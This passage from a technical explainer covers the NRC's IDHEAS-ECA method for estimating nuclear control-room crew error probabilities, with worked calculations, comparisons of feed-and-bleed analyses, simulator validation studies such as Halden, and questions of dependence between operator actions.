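| Detection | 0.003, for a few competing signals | Alarm hard to pick out (3); related readings on separate screens (1.5) | 0.003 × 3.5 = 0.0105 |
| Understanding | 0.001, the minimum | Related readings on separate screens (2) | 0.0020 |
| Decision-making | 0.001, the minimum | None, since the procedure says to close the valve | 0.0010 |
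| Action execution | 0.0001, the minimum | Poor feedback from the screen (4.5); weak checking by colleagues (10) | 0.0001 × 13.5 = 0.00135 |

The task succeeds only if every function does, so the analyst multiplies the chances of success, much as in the first-failure calculation for Fass's red lever:

P(task) = 1 − (1 − 0.0105)(1 − 0.0020)(1 − 0.0010)(1 − 0.00135) = 0.0148

With several critical tasks, the analyst would combine their probabilities in the same way. The result is called Pc, and it assumes that the crew has enough time. The chance that they do not, Pt, is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

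Pt = P(T(required) > T(available)) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *F* is the cumulative distribution of the time required and *f* is the probability density of the time available. Suppose the crew typically needs 10 minutes and has 20, and that both times follow lognormal distributions, with spreads of 0.28 and 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. The 0.28 comes from an analysis of how long operators took over control-room actions. For two lognormal distributions, the integral reduces to

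Pt = 1 − Φ(ln(20/10) ÷ √(0.28² + 0.15²)) = 1 − Φ(2.18) = 0.0146

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The overall probability of failure is then

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt) = 1 − (0.9852)(0.9854) = 0.029

or about 1 in 34. Pt covers only the clock. If hurrying makes the crew careless, the analyst adds time pressure as a factor in Pc.

### What the largest number points to

Detection accounts for about 70 percent of Pc, but shortening the procedure would reduce the overall probability more than improving the display would. An analyst who looked only at the worst function would miss this. A shorter procedure that cut the typical time from 10 minutes to 7 would lower the overall probability to 0.015, without making any function more reliable. Making the alarm stand out and putting the related readings on one screen would lower Pc to 0.0063 and the overall probability to 0.021.

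Looking only at the largest probability can also lead to the wrong fix. Suppose the screen shows the relief valve as closed when it is open, as the light at Three Mile Island led operators to believe. The NRC's table gives misleading key information an error rate of 0.3 for understanding and decision-making, and none for detection, because the operator has read the display correctly. The probability that understanding fails is then 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, which is far higher than the other probabilities. Someone who saw only the totals might send the crew for training in reactor physics, although the factor behind the 0.6 is misleading information from the indicator. IDHEAS therefore assigns an input-channel fault to one of the operator's functions but records where the fault came from, and analysts need to read that record to trace it.

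If the procedure also lacks an instruction for operators to confirm data that might mislead them, another weight of 30 applies, and the formula gives 9.3. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this is best read as meaning that the crew will almost certainly fail. That describes Three Mile Island reasonably well, but it is hardly a prediction if the factors were chosen knowing what happened there.

### Two analyses of the same action

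Plants with pressurised-water reactors have a last resort called feed and bleed. If the steam generators lose their water supply, operators pump water directly into the reactor circuit and let hot water and steam out through the relief valves. The NRC's manual uses this action as a worked example. Hunter, Pan and colleagues analysed it again in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, for a plant that has lost its outside power.

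| Function | NRC manual | Hunter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Understanding | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Decision-making | 0.0012 | Not needed |
| Action execution | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Pc | 0.0082 | 0.004 |

Both totals are well below the 0.02 in the NRC's standard plant models, and they differ by a factor of two, which is small for this field. The thirtyfold disagreement over action is more troubling. In the manual, the action has many steps, and a note telling operators to work quickly adds time pressure. Hunter and colleagues considered the steps short and straightforward. An engineer would conclude from the first analysis that simplifying the procedure is as worthwhile as improving the alarms, and from the second that it is hardly worth doing. Unfamiliarity with the method can't explain the disagreement, since Xing and Chang co-wrote both analyses.

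Decision-making is even less settled. Hunter and colleagues left it out because the procedure tells operators to start feed and bleed, but they acknowledged that a crew might hesitate while trying to restore the normal water supply. In that case, Pc could rise to 0.02. The manual's sample worksheet suggests treating hesitation as a conflict between goals, which has a base rate of 0.14. One judgement about the crew therefore determines whether decision-making is irrelevant or by far the most likely function to fail.

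The time calculation has a similar weakness. Four plants' estimates of how long their crews would need ranged from 2 to 8 minutes, although their procedures should be nearly identical. Hunter and colleagues settled on 5 minutes, with 20 available. Pt was 0.02 when they assumed that the slowest crews would take about three times as long as the typical crew, and 0.0005 when they assumed twice as long.

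### Using the method after an event

The NRC also uses IDHEAS-ECA to judge how serious real events and inspection findings were. The analyst takes the failures that occurred as given and estimates how likely the remaining safeguards, including the operators, were to fail. *The IDHEAS Program*, an NRC schedule for a 2021 conference session, lists a talk on using the method to analyze a low-power trip at the Turkey Point plant in Florida.

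An accident investigator at Davis-Besse would ask why the operators took about 20 minutes to close the block valve, whereas an analyst assessing the event would ask how likely another crew was to take even longer, perhaps at full power, and what would have happened then. The breakdown by function helps show which conditions made the event dangerous, but it is not evidence of what the crew on duty noticed or thought.

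### Where the error rates come from

The NRC's staff gathered error rates from plant records, simulators and published experiments, including one in which pilots had to notice a de-icing cue while dealing with air traffic control. They gave the most weight to data that researchers had collected systematically in nuclear plants, and the least to laboratory experiments with students. The data were sparse, so the staff filled the gaps by interpolation and judgement.

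For many conditions, the NRC had evidence of harm but no usable error rate, and entered a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 as a placeholder. Every condition in the staffing table has a weight of 1.1, so the absence of a key person raises the error rate by only a tenth. That table includes a lack of checking by colleagues, but a separate table on work processes gives almost the same condition a weight of 10 for detection and action. In the touchscreen example, choosing the staffing entry instead would have cut the probability of an action failure from 0.00135 to 0.00046. The NRC warns analysts against counting one condition twice, but here they also need to know which entry is based on data.

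### Comparisons with real crews

The best evidence about human reliability methods comes from two studies that the NRC published in 2014 and 2016, before IDHEAS-ECA existed. In both, analysts predicted how crews would handle simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did.

The international study tested 14 crews in the Halden research simulator in Norway. One part was close to a controlled version of Three Mile Island. A relief valve stayed partly open, and the crew needed to close its block valve within five minutes. All seven crews whose indicator showed the relief valve as open succeeded, and all seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed failed. Several teams of analysts underestimated the probability of error for the hardest actions in the study, which are the ones a risk assessment most needs to get right.

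The US study used four crews and had more than one team of analysts apply each method, so the researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts. The NRC concludes that much of the disagreement arises before any calculation, when analysts decide what the crew will face and what could go wrong. Weak guidance on that stage was one of the NRC's main reasons for developing IDHEAS. The two analyses of feed and bleed suggest that better guidance has not removed the problem, which also affects people who code past accidents.

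Neither study could check small probabilities. If 14 crews all succeed at a task, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 0.19, at 95 percent confidence. To show that it was below 0.004, researchers would need about 750 crews with no failures. Simulator studies can show whether analysts recognise the difficult actions and rank them sensibly, but the exact probabilities for easy actions are almost impossible to test.

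Tests of IDHEAS-ECA itself have been modest, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of its predictions with crews' errors. In 2019 six analysts used its software to estimate errors with portable emergency equipment, but they skipped studying the scenario and breaking it into tasks. The NRC describes this exercise as "neither verification nor validation", since it showed only that people could use the software to produce a number. Another six analysts worked through six examples in 2021 while the staff developed guidance on dependence. Stetkar (2020) reviewed the previous version in the 98-page *Comments and Questions on RIL-2020-02*, but a review can't show whether predictions are accurate. The NRC also released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) for the underlying database, which is useful but doesn't test the method's predictions.

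### Do the functions fail independently?

The NRC defines each function's probability of failure on the condition that the earlier functions succeeded, so "failure of understanding" means misunderstanding cues that the crew has correctly detected. The chances of success can therefore be multiplied without assuming that the functions fail independently, an assumption that would be hard to defend when fatigue or distraction affects several at once. However, the data in the tables mostly don't meet this condition, because they come from many separate experiments, few of which measured one function only in people who had just succeeded at another.

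Treating the functions as independent probably makes little difference within a single task. In an invented example, a crew is exhausted on one shift in ten. Two functions each fail 10 percent of the time on those shifts and 0.1 percent of the time on the others, for an average of 1.09 percent. Treating them as independent gives a 2.17 percent chance that at least one fails, compared with a true figure of 2.08 percent.

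The result is very different if an accident happens only when two separate actions both fail. With the same numbers, assuming the failures are independent gives a probability of 0.00012 that both occur, but the true probability is 0.0010, about eight times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the exhausted shifts. Risk assessments depend heavily on such combinations because a plant normally has more than one safeguard.

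The NRC has a separate model for dependence between actions. The analyst asks how failing at the first action would change the conditions for the second, identifies the functions and factors affected, and recalculates the second action's error probability. At Three Mile Island, a crew that believed the relief valve was closed was more likely to misjudge the need for emergency cooling. An analyst could represent this with the factor for a mismatched mental model, which raises the base error rate for understanding from 0.001 to 0.026. A slow first action can also leave less time for the second.

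Recovery is harder to handle because the manual gives criteria for deciding whether it is possible but no values for *Re*. The choice of value can matter a lot. In the touchscreen example, an *Re* of 10 would reduce the probability of a detection error from 0.0105 to about 0.001, a larger improvement than the redesigned display achieved for that function. An earlier version of IDHEAS, for accidents that begin while the reactor is at power, used expert estimates from 2 to 20. The base rates already allow for people checking their own work and one another's, and the NRC warns that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors", since the conditions that caused a mistake often make it harder to notice. The Halden crews with the false indicator had good reason to check the valve again, but the screen would have shown the same false reading.
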